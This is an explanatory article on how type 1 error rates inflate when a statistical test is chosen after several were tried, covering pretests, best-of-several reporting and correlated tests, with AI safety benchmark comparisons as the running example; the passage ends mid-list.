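# False positives when a safety evaluation's reported test is chosen after several were tried

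## Statistical tests, their errors, and what a safety evaluation claims

A statistical test is a rule for deciding, from limited and noisy data, whether to reject a claim. A test at the 5% level rejects a true claim 5% of the time, provided that the test was chosen without looking at the data. Someone who runs several tests and publishes the most favourable one will reject true claims more often than that, even if each test is sound on its own. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, largely in medicine and the social sciences. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where developers run many safety evaluations on a model before release and then decide what to publish.

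### Basic terms

A statistical test assesses a claim called the null hypothesis. This is usually a claim of no difference, for example that two drugs work equally well or that two AI models give harmful answers equally often. The tester reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and can work out its distribution beforehand by assuming the null hypothesis is true. A common test statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error.

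The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the measurement on fresh data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n) for an observed score s that averages n yes-or-no results. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many questions.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Under a true null hypothesis, the p-value is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, below 0.20 in 20% and below 0.50 in half. This follows from the definition, because a p-value below 0.05 means that the statistic is among the most extreme 5% of results the null hypothesis would produce. (With counts, which take only whole-number values, the spread is only approximately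 even.) Each further test of a true null hypothesis has its own 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type 1 error, or false positive. The probability of making one is the type 1 error rate, and the rate a test is designed to have is its nominal level, written α and usually 5%. A type 2 error is a failure to reject a false null hypothesis. Power is the probability of avoiding a type 2 error by detecting a real difference. The tester sets α directly, but power depends on the size of the true difference and the amount of data. In one of Miller's worked examples, an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions.

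A confidence interval presents the same uncertainty as a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of datasets. Error bars on a chart normally show either this interval or one standard error on each side, so readers need to know which.

### From a score to a claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In a safety benchmark, the task is often a set of prompts that ask for harmful help, the metric is the share of answers that withhold it, and the phenomenon is harmlessness. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, contains a typical case. Across prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, 94.67% (± 0.73%) of the new model's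 responses did not facilitate the requested harm, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The newer model did worse by about 2.2 standard errors if the ± figures are standard errors, or about 4.4 if they are 95% intervals. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on either reading.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Ordinary benchmarks measure only whether a model can perform a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability evaluation must also establish how that performance changes a credible path to harm. Testers often remove the model's safeguards first, since a refusal would hide the ability. Anthropic did so for several of its biology tests and set cut-offs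 for a "notable" result, such as a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

Claiming that a model is safe goes beyond reporting these numbers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a 2026 position paper, separates a descriptive result (the model scored X% on a benchmark) from the normative claim that the model is safe enough or that its risks are adequately mitigated. Developers move from the result to the claim in two main ways.

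A safety evaluation may compare a model with an earlier one. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In everyday English "significantly" means "a good deal", so the word alone does not show that anyone ran a statistical test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from an outside biosecurity group, describes mixed changes in biological capability relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step up.

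The other form is the rule-out claim, which states that a dangerous capability lies below a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", its line for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. These thresholds are described in words, with no benchmark score attached. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, for example, applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic based its judgement on expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful help) and a tabletop exercise as well as automated scores. An evaluation score is therefore one input to a rule-out claim, and any statistical test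 behind the claim needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the model is dangerous.

### Ten benchmarks and two equally safe models

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on ten safety benchmarks of 500 prompts each. The benchmarks share no prompts, so a lucky result on one doesn't change the odds of a lucky result on another. Unknown to the developer, both models give harmful answers 10% of the time on every benchmark. The null hypothesis, that the new model is no safer, is therefore true in all ten cases, and any finding of an improvement is a false positive.

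The arithmetic for one benchmark runs as follows:

- The standard error of one model's score is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.
- The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.34² + 1.34²) = 1.90 points.
- A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an improvement of 1.645 standard errors, and 1.645 × 1.90 = 3.1 points.

The developer therefore declares the new model safer if, out of 500 answers, it gives at least 16 fewer harmful ones than its predecessor. Each model would give 50 on average. The test is one-sided because the developer is looking only for an improvement. A two-sided test would require a difference of 3.7 percentage points. In practice the developer would not know the true rate of 10% and would use the observed rates instead, which moves the threshold a little.

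Suppose the old model gives 50 harmful answers and the new one gives 30. The difference is 4 points, or 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.018 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.7 points. This finding meets the usual standards, but in this example it is a false positive.

The same test often misses real but moderate improvements. If the new model's true rate were 7%, the developer would detect the improvement about 47% of the time, and if it were 5%, about 87% of the time. A developer whose model is somewhat safer than the old one therefore has a reason to try a second benchmark when the first shows no improvement. A developer whose model is only as safe as the old one sees the same kind of result and has the same reason to try again.

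Comparing the two models prompt by prompt can shrink the standard error. The calculation above treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of prompts, but both models answer the same 500, and some prompts are likely to be hard for both. Subtracting the scores on each prompt removes this shared difficulty. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of the difference falls by 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. With r = 0.5, the standard error in the example drops from 1.90 to 1.34 points and the threshold from 3.1 to 2.2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Wang (2025) showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than a comparison of averages. Pairing leaves the type 1 error rate at 5%, because the threshold shrinks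 along with the standard error.

### Error bars on model evaluations

A standard error depends on which sources of variation it includes. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The 1.9 points in the example refer to the wider population, so they include the chance variation from which 500 prompts were chosen for the benchmark. Error bars for the fixed questions alone would be narrower, and two models may differ significantly on those questions without differing significantly on the wider population. For safety, the wider population is usually what matters, because users will not limit themselves to the benchmark's prompts.

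Results on related questions, such as the same question in ten languages, are not independent evidence. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark of this kind, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, which assumes independence. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, it was about three times the naive one.

Many safety evaluations also use a second AI model to grade the answers, and the grade depends on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that naive standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. If the standard error of a difference is 53% too small, a nominal 5% one-sided test rejects a true null hypothesis about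 22% of the time, even when it is the only test run and was chosen in advance. If the standard error is 70% too small, the rate is about 31%. These rates are probably too high for a comparison of two models under the same grader, because part of the grading error then cancels.

Evaluation results are often reported without error bars. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those were research papers, not developers' release documents, and Anthropic's system card does include ± figures beside its harmlessness scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that commonly used industry products such as promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave offered no measure of uncertainty. Consistent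 practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge" in January 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

If nobody ran a statistical test, there is no p-value or nominal level, and a false positive means that the developer publishes the conclusion that the new model is safer when it is not. Any rule for reaching conclusions has a false-positive rate, even if nobody has calculated it. Miller describes the usual attitude to evaluations as "highest number is best". A developer who followed that rule in the example would announce an improvement whenever the new model gave even one fewer harmful answer, which happens about 48% of the time on a single benchmark. A developer can measure such a rate directly by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting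 Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this sort.

### Three ways of choosing a test from the data

The 5% rate in the example applies to a developer who names one benchmark and one test beforehand. If the data influence the choice, the relevant set grows to include all the candidate tests, which are those the developer ran or would have run if the data had been different. The reported test is the one whose result the developer publishes.

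A developer can use a preliminary test, or pretest, to choose the main test. For example, the developer might check whether the two models' answers are correlated across prompts, then run a paired test if they are and an unpaired test if they are not. Only one main test is run, but the same data determine both which test it is and its result. The type 1 error rate among the datasets that lead to the paired test (a conditional error rate) can differ from the rate for the whole procedure, including the pretest (the overall error rate).

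Alternatively, the developer runs every candidate test and reports the best result. With the ten benchmarks, the developer would publish the one on which the new model improved most. Each test still has a 5% false positive rate, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows a false improvement is about 40%.

A developer with ten benchmarks may also run them in turn and stop when one passes. If the first two show nothing and the third shows an improvement, the developer can truthfully disclose having run three tests. The other seven are still candidate tests, because the developer would have continued to them if the third had failed. Adding prompts to a single benchmark and testing again after each batch follows the same pattern. The pattern also occurs when a developer, only after a disappointing score, checks the grading for mistakes, corrects them and reruns the test, although this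 looks like ordinary diligence.

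## When a preliminary test picks the main test

Most statistical tests are valid only under certain assumptions, for example that the data follow a bell-shaped normal distribution or that two groups are equally variable. Textbooks often advise researchers to check these assumptions with a pretest and use the result to choose the main test.

### The two-stage procedure

The procedure has four steps:

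1. The researcher states the main null hypothesis, such as no difference between two groups, and names two candidate tests, A and B. Test A requires some assumption. Test B does not, but it usually has less power when the assumption holds.
2. The researcher runs a pretest of the assumption at a chosen level, often 5%.
3. If the pretest does not reject the assumption, the data pass and the researcher runs test A. Otherwise the data fail and the researcher runs test B.
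4. The researcher compares the p-value of the chosen test with 5%, as if no other test had been possible.

Passing a pretest is often weak evidence that the assumption holds, because a pretest on a small sample has little power, so most datasets pass even when the assumption is false.

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two conditional error rates:

overall error rate = P(pass) × P(reject given pass) + P(fail) × P(reject given fail)

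Here "reject" means that the chosen main test rejects a true null hypothesis.

The conditional rates can differ from 5% even when test A is sound. Suppose the main null hypothesis is true in 1,000 datasets, test A would reject it in 50, and 800 of the datasets pass the pretest. If the pretest and test A are independent, about 40 of the 50 false positives fall among the 800, so test A's conditional error rate is still 5%. If they are related, the number may be 48, for a conditional rate of 6%, or 24, for a rate of 3%. They often are related, because both are calculated from the same data. For instance, one extreme value can make a sample look non-normal and also shift its mean.

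Checking a sample for normality before choosing the main test can itself violate the assumption of normality. The statistician Christian Hennig calls this the goodness-of-fit paradox in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*. A normal population occasionally produces odd-looking samples. If a researcher uses a different test for those, the remaining samples are too regular to be a fair draw from a normal population. Hennig notes that this distortion disappears when the pretest and the main test are independent, but that they are rarely exactly independent.

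The formula also implies that the overall false-positive rate cannot exceed 10% if each test, run alone on every dataset, would have a 5% rate. Test A's false positives among passing datasets are only some of the ones it would produce across all datasets, so they add at most 5% to the overall rate. Test B's false positives among failing datasets add at most another 5% for the same reason. The overall rate can exceed 10% only if one of the tests has a false-positive rate above 5% when run alone, which usually means test A when its assumption is false.

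The pretest in the earlier example of two equally safe models is harmless. In that example, a developer checks whether the two models' answers are correlated across 500 prompts, then runs a paired test if they are and an unpaired test if they are not. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of the difference between their scores but leaves the correlation unchanged. The pretest and the main test are therefore uncorrelated, and with 500 prompts they are close to independent. The pretest would miss a real correlation of 0.09 about half the time. When it does, the unpaired standard error is about 5% too large, which lowers the false-positive rate of the example's one-sided test from 5% to about 4.2%. A check for correlation among related prompts, such as translations of one question, carries more risk, because missing that correlation makes the standard error too small.

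### Pretests for normality

The most familiar pretest is for normality. Many researchers run the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard normality test, and use the result to choose between Student's t test and the Mann-Whitney U test. Student's t test compares the means of two groups and is exact when both come from normal distributions with equal variance. The Mann-Whitney U test uses only the ranks of the observations, so it does not need normal data.

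In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) simulated this procedure. They drew both samples in each pair from the same population, so any significant difference was a false positive. The population was normal, uniform (all values in a range equally likely) or exponential (many small values and a few large ones), and each sample had 10 to 50 observations. The pretest level ranged from 0.5% to 10%, and the main tests used a two-sided 5% level.

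The simulations covered two pretest strategies. With separate pretests, each sample had to pass its own Shapiro-Wilk test before the t test was run. The pooled pretest subtracted each sample's mean from its values, combined the differences from both samples and ran a single Shapiro-Wilk test on them. To measure the conditional error rates, the simulations drew pairs of samples until 10,000 had passed the pretest and, in another run, until 10,000 had failed. To measure the overall error rate, they applied the whole procedure to 100,000 pairs.

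The table gives the false-positive rates for exponential samples at the 5% pretest level.

| Observations per sample | t test after a pass, separate pretests | t test after a pass, pooled pretest | U test after a fail, separate pretests | Overall, separate pretests | Overall, pooled pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 31.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
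| 30 | 15.3% | 61.1% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 16.8% | 83.9% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 18.8% | not available | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Without any pretest, the t test's false-positive rate on exponential samples was between 4.4% and 5.1%, so the test works well on skewed data, and the high rates in the table come from selection. Samples from an exponential population rarely look normal, and those that do are unrepresentative of it. The larger the sample, the more unusual it has to be to pass the pretest. The pooled pretest checks twice as many observations at once, which probably explains why its conditional rates are higher.

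The decomposition shows why the overall rate stayed near 5%. Take samples of 30 with separate pretests, where the t test gave 15.3% false positives after a pass and the U test gave 5.0% after a fail. Rochon and colleagues put the pretest's power at nearly 100% in the settings where the t test does worst, so very few pairs reach the t test. If as many as 1 pair in 100 passed, the overall rate would be

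0.01 × 15.3% + 0.99 × 5.0% = 5.1%.

About 10% of the pairs would have to pass for the overall rate to reach 6%.

The pattern reverses with normal populations. The t test's false positive rate stayed at 5% when the data passed the pretest, but the U test's rate did not stay at 5% when the data failed it. With samples of 10 and a pooled pretest at the 0.5% level, the U test gave 15.3% false positives among the datasets that failed. Only about 0.5% of normal datasets fail such a pretest, however, so the overall rate was 5.1%.

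The U test's false positive rate after a failed pretest was highest for uniform populations, reaching 23.3% with separate pretests at the 0.5% level and samples of 10. Usually only one sample in a failing pair was odd enough to fail, so the U test compared it with an ordinary sample and found a difference. With the pooled pretest, the U test's rate on uniform data fell as low as 1.1%, while the t test's rate after a passed pretest rose as high as 52.9%.

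The overall rate was between 4.7% and 5.6% for every population, sample size, pretest level and strategy, but one of these figures is doubtful. For exponential samples of 10 with separate pretests at the 0.5% level, both conditional rates were 6.0% and the overall rate was 5.0%. The overall rate is an average of the two conditional rates, so all three should be equal. The gap is too large to be simulation noise, so the overall rate for very small skewed samples may be closer to 6%.

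Rochon and colleagues concluded that the normality pretest is formally incorrect but does little harm in the cases they examined. In their view, the conditional rates describe an unlikely researcher who keeps collecting samples until the data pass. The 15.3% error rate for t tests run after a pass applies only if the population is exponential, and a pass is strong evidence that it is not. Suppose that half of all populations are normal and half are exponential, with samples of 30. About 90% of the normal pairs pass both pretests, compared with at most about 1% of the exponential pairs. About 99% of the pairs that pass are therefore normal, and the average false-positive rate among all passing pairs is 5.1%.

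### Pretests that raise the overall rate

The normality pretest does less harm than other pretests. The harm is small because both main tests were nearly valid on their own and the pretest flagged almost all of the large skewed samples.

The log-rank test compares survival in two groups of patients. It has the most power under proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio between the two groups' death rates stays constant over time. Some cancer drugs take months to work, so the ratio changes, and a test that gives more weight to late deaths may then have more power. *A two-step testing approach for comparing time-to-event data* (Brugger, Friede and colleagues, 2024) simulates a procedure that first tests for proportional hazards, then runs the log-rank test if the data pass and an alternative test if they fail.

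A simulation covered 100,000 trials of 400 patients each, with identical survival in both groups and a nominal one-sided level of 2.5%. Trials that passed the pretest were analyzed with the log-rank test, and those that failed were analyzed with a weighted alternative. The overall false positive rate was at least 3% for pretest levels between 15% and 50% when the alternative was either a test that gives extra weight to late deaths or max-combo, which takes the largest of several differently weighted statistics. A more mildly weighted test produced no clear inflation. The excess came from trials that failed the pretest, where the weighted tests' p-values clustered near 0 and 1. The log-rank p-values in trials that passed showed no clear distortion. Because both main tests are valid when survival is identical, the overall rate could not have exceeded the sum of their nominal levels, 5%.

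Brugger and colleagues restored the 2.5% error rate by shuffling the treatment labels 2,500 times, repeating both the preliminary and main tests each time, and comparing the original p-value with those from the shuffled data. This reduced power somewhat, and it guarantees the error rate only for the null hypothesis that the two survival curves are identical.

**Carryover in crossover trials.** In a crossover trial, each patient receives two treatments in random order. The effect of the first treatment may carry over into the second period. For many years the standard analysis began with a pretest for carryover, according to *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione, 2014). If the pretest did not detect carryover, the analyst used both periods; otherwise the analyst used only the first, which carryover cannot affect. Freeman (1989) derived a formula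 for how often the resulting confidence intervals contain the true value, and judged the procedure "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

A calculation shows that it goes wrong even when there is no carryover and the treatments are equally good. The pretest compares patients' totals over the two periods. The both-period test compares the differences between their periods, which are unrelated to the totals if the periods are equally variable, so its rate after a pass stays at 5%. But the first-period test uses half of the same data that make up the totals. If each patient's two results have a correlation of 0.5, the first-period statistic and the pretest statistic have a correlation of 0.87. A large chance difference in the first period therefore tends to fail the pretest and then appear as a treatment effect. With a pretest at the 10% level, the first-period test rejects in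 about 37% of failing datasets, and the overall rate is

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 37% = 8.2%.

This false positive rate is close to the 10% maximum for two valid tests. If there is carryover and the pretest does not detect it, the test that uses both periods is also biased.

**Equal variances.** The usual t test pools the two groups' variances into one estimate, which is appropriate if the variances are equal. Welch's t test estimates them separately. Researchers often choose between the two by first testing whether the variances are equal. According to Rochon and colleagues' summary, Zimmerman concluded in a series of papers that this practice neither maintains the significance level nor protects power.

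The harm is greatest when the smaller group is the more variable one, because pooling then makes the standard error too small. Suppose one group has 20 members and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the other has 80 members and a standard deviation of 1. The pooled t test rejects a true null hypothesis about 12% of the time. The standard 5% pretest for equal variances fails to detect the difference in a little over a third of datasets, and using it to choose between the pooled test and Welch's test gives an overall false positive rate of roughly 7%. Running Welch's test every time would keep the rate near 5%.

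**Hausman pretests.** Economists often have several years of data on the same people and want to estimate how an outcome changes with some factor x, but the people also differ in unmeasured ways. A fixed-effects model removes those differences by comparing each person only with the same person in other years. A random-effects model also compares different people, which makes it more precise but biases it if the unmeasured differences are correlated with x. The Hausman pretest checks for that correlation by comparing the slope within people with the slope between people. If the two slopes don't differ significantly, the analyst uses the random-effects model.

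Guggenberger (2010) examined the false-positive rate of this procedure in theory and in simulations. Kabaila and colleagues extended the work to confidence intervals. In one case, with 100 people observed three times each and a 5% pretest, a nominal 95% interval contained the true slope only about 75% of the time at worst. The matching test rejects the true value whenever the interval misses it, so its worst false-positive rate was about 25%. This exceeds the 10% ceiling because the random-effects test is invalid when the correlation is not zero. The procedure does worst when the correlation is large enough to bias the random-effects estimate but small enough for the pretest to miss it often.

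A larger sample does not solve this. Kabaila and colleagues plotted the interval's coverage (how often it contains the true value) against the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of people. The curve had nearly the same shape for 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 people. With ten times as many people, the worst case is about as bad but occurs at a correlation about a third as large.

Raising the pretest's significance level from 5% to 50% brought the worst-case coverage much closer to 95%, because the analyst then uses the safer fixed-effects model more often. Kabaila and colleagues suggest that the Hausman pretest could remain useful at the higher level. Contrary to the usual intuition, a stricter significance level is less cautious in a pretest, because it makes the assumption being tested harder to reject.

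To estimate a policy's effect, researchers often compare how an outcome changed in places that adopted the policy with how it changed elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers commonly test whether the trends were parallel before the policy and go ahead with the comparison if they find no significant difference.

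Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated studies in which the policy had no effect but the groups were already drifting apart by 0.10 standard deviations per period. Without a pretest, 71.7% of the datasets showed a false effect, compared with 24.9% of those that passed the pretest. The pretest cut the false-positive rate by about two-thirds, but left it at nearly five times the nominal 5%. Ghose Chowdhury describes this as inflation caused by the pretest, which is true only relative to the nominal 5%, since the rate was higher without the pretest.

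This is again a result of selection, as Roth (2022) explained. When a real drift exists, the datasets that pass the pretest are those in which noise happened to hide it, and the same noise distorts the estimate of the policy's effect. Smaller drifts are harder to detect. With 1,000 units and a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period, the pretest detected the drift 63% of the time.

This procedure often has no test B. If the trends differ, the researcher may abandon the study and never publish a result from the failing dataset. The conditional rate of 24.9% then applies to published studies with this amount of drift. Ghose Chowdhury recommends reporting the estimate whether or not the pretest passes, along with an analysis of how much the conclusion depends on parallel trends.

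### Selection rules that find the right model in large samples

Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that a consistent selection rule lets researchers ignore the selection step once the sample is large enough. A rule is consistent if its probability of choosing the right model approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of x on an outcome and is unsure whether to control for another variable, z. The researcher keeps z in the model if its t statistic is larger than √(ln n), where n is the sample size. This cutoff comes from the Bayesian information criterion, a widely used selection rule. The rule is consistent, meaning that it almost always makes the right choice about z once n is large enough. The cutoff rises with n, so if z has no effect, the rule eventually excludes it almost every time. If z has some fixed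 effect, its t statistic grows in proportion to √n and overtakes the cutoff, so the rule eventually keeps it almost every time.

At any given sample size, however, some effects of z lie right at the cutoff, and the researcher then drops z about half the time. Dropping it shifts part of its effect onto x. Suppose that x has no effect and that its correlation with z is 0.7. The size of the shift, measured in standard errors, is then 0.98 times the cutoff:

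- With n = 100, the cutoff is 2.15 and the shift is 2.1 standard errors. After dropping z, the researcher finds a false effect of x 56% of the time. After keeping z, the rate is 5%. The overall rate is 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 30%.
- With n = 10,000, the cutoff is 3.03 and the shift is 3.0 standard errors. The rate after dropping z is 84%, and the overall rate is about 45%.

The effect of z that inflates the false-positive rate is about seven times smaller in the larger sample, yet the rate is higher. Consistency is a property that holds for each fixed effect as the sample grows. It doesn't limit the worst-case false-positive rate at any particular sample size, and the researcher doesn't know how close the true effect is to the cutoff.

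Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, proved that a researcher cannot reliably estimate the distortion from the data and correct for it. They studied the distribution of an estimate conditional on the selected model. For any fixed set of true effects, it is easy to construct an approximation to this distribution whose error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. But for every such approximation, and at every large sample size, the probability of a substantial error stays above a fixed positive number for some true effects. These effects can lie within a region that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same scale as the standard error.

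The proof covers selection by a series of significance tests and by Akaike's information criterion, another common rule. Leeb and Pötscher expect the same result for most or all selection procedures. The proof also rules out resampling, which repeatedly redraws the data to see how much an estimate varies, as a solution. Conditional inference avoids the difficulty by building a new test that accounts for the selection step.

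### Whether to pretest

García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, reviews studies of pretests for normality, equal variances and constant error variance in regression, and reports that almost all the studies recommend abandoning such pretests. One of the studies, by Wells and Hintze, calls checking assumptions on the data to be analysed "a fruitless endeavor".

García-Pérez accepts that ignoring a test's assumptions can be just as bad as pretesting them, because an unsuitable test has an uncontrolled error rate too. The paper suggests three alternatives. Researchers can use a procedure whose error rate accounts for both the pretest and the main test, although statisticians have derived few of these. They can also use a classical test known to tolerate violations of its assumptions, or a newer method designed to do so. The last two make the pretest unnecessary.

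Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, describes the evidence on combined procedures as mixed but reports a theorem by Shamsudheen and Hennig that identifies a general setting in which checking the model first is an advantage. Much of the critical literature examines one population at a time, and the better of the two tests for any single population is hard to beat. But a researcher who doesn't know the population doesn't know which test is better. Always running test A gives poor results when the assumption is false, while always running test B loses power when it is true. Choosing between them with a pretest that usually distinguishes the two situations can do better on average than always running either one.

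The advantage depends on test A performing badly when its assumption fails. The simulations by Rochon and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. They measured the power to detect a real difference with samples of 30 and separate pretests at the 5% level:

| Population | Always t test | Always U test | Pretest, then t or U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.7% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Uniform | 74.8% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
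| Exponential | 72.1% | 61.2% | 61.0% |

The t test had the most power in all three populations, including the two that violate its assumption, and its false-positive rate was close to 5% in all three. The pretest could only lead the researcher away from the better test, so Rochon and colleagues call it unnecessary.

The theorem and the critical studies are therefore compatible. A pretest is pointless if one test works well whether or not the assumption holds, as the t test did here and as Welch's test does for unequal variances. It is dangerous if it often misses violations that seriously bias test A, as the Hausman pretest does at the 5% level. It can help if violations are either too small to matter or large enough to detect. Kabaila and colleagues likewise say that the effects of data-based model selection range from benign to very harmful and that each case needs separate study.

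If the researcher has written down the rule for choosing the main test, anyone can simulate both stages under a true null hypothesis and count the false positives. Some authors recommend replacing the formal pretest with a look at a graph, but García-Pérez points out that the choice of test still depends on the data. Nobody can calculate the overall error rate of a choice made by eye unless the researcher states the rule for making it.

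## Reporting the best of several tests

A researcher who uses a pretest to choose between two valid main tests runs only one of them, and the overall error rate cannot exceed 10%. If the researcher instead runs every candidate test and publishes the most favourable result, the limit rises with each test added. How close the error rate comes to that limit depends on how strongly the tests are correlated.

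### Independent tests

Suppose that k tests are independent, each has level α, and every null hypothesis is true. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, so all k avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k

The familywise error rate, the probability that at least one of several tests gives a false positive, is also the false-positive rate of a developer who publishes only the best result, because the best result is significant whenever any of them is. With the ten benchmarks in the earlier example, the probability that none gives a false positive is 0.95^10 = 0.599, so a developer whose new model is no safer than the old one can announce an improvement 40.1% of the time. With 14 benchmarks, a false announcement is more likely than not.

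Even if the tests are not independent, the false-positive rate cannot exceed kα. When all k null hypotheses are true, the tests produce an average of kα false positives per dataset, because averages add whether or not the tests are related. Each dataset with any false positives has at least one, so the share of such datasets cannot exceed that average. For ten tests at α = 0.05, the limit is 50%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides α by k, relies on this limit.

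The false-positive rate reaches the ceiling when no dataset can produce two false positives. For example, a tester might run one test for an improvement on a benchmark and another for a deterioration, each at the 5% level, and publish whichever is significant. The two tests can never both be significant, so the false-positive rate is exactly 10%. An ordinary two-sided test avoids this by allowing only 2.5% in each direction.

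These rates apply when the new model is no safer on any of the benchmarks. If it is truly safer on four of the ten, only the other six can produce a false positive, and the chance that at least one does is 26.5%. The best result will then often be a real improvement.

### Correlated tests

Positive correlation lowers the familywise error rate, because the false positives tend to fall in the same datasets. The simplest model of this gives every pair of tests the same correlation, ρ. Each test statistic is the sum of a shared part, M, and a part of its own, Eᵢ:

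Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

M and all the Eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Once M is fixed, the tests are independent, so the formula for independent tests applies. Averaging over all values of M gives the one-factor formula:

error rate = 1 − ∫ Φ((c − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ))^k φ(m) dm

Here c is the cutoff for significance (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test), Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ is the normal density.

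For example, with ten tests and ρ = 0.5, each test has a 1% chance of a false positive in a dataset with M = 0, and the chance of at least one among the ten is about 10%. In a dataset with M = 2, each test has a 37% chance, and at least one false positive is almost certain. Averaged over all datasets, the false-positive rate is 5% for a single test and 24.7% for the best of ten.

The table gives the false-positive rate for the best of k one-sided tests at the 5% level.

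| Number of tests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 15% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.5% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 15.2% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 33.9% | 19.0% | 100% |

Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, used a more general formula that allows each pair of measures to have a different correlation. For ten measures correlated at 0.2, they report a false positive rate of 34%, which matches the table. Weak correlation only slightly reduces the false positive rate, and even at a correlation of 0.8, reporting the best of ten tests gives three times the nominal rate.

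### Which correlation matters

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the test statistics when the null hypotheses are true. If ρ is positive, a lucky result on one test makes a lucky result on another more likely.

The statistics of two tests on the same data are usually very highly correlated. In large normal samples, for example, the t and Mann-Whitney U statistics have a correlation of about 0.98, and a researcher who runs both tests at the two-sided 5% level and reports the smaller p-value has a false-positive rate of about 6%. Choosing between the two tests with a normality pretest can't push the rate above about 6% in such samples, because a false positive still requires at least one of the tests to reject.

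Two benchmarks with different prompts may have correlated scores across models, because a model with good safety training does well on both. But even a correlation of 0.9 across 50 models would not mean that testing on both is much like testing on one, because the false-positive rate concerns a single pair of models whose true rates of harmful answers are fixed. The observed difference between those two models varies with which prompts happened to be in the benchmark and how each model happened to answer. If the benchmarks' prompts are unrelated, this noise is close to independent between them, so the 40.1% false-positive rate for ten benchmarks still applies.

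A judge model (an AI model that grades the answers) can add dependence if it grades all ten benchmarks. Suppose its grades slightly favour the new model's style of refusal. All ten differences then shift in the new model's favour together. Suppose also that this shared error varies from judge to judge, with a standard deviation half as large as the sampling error on one benchmark. The effect on the false-positive rate depends on the standard error:

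- If the standard error includes the judge's error, the tests have a correlation of 0.2, and the rate for the best of ten falls from 40% to 34%.
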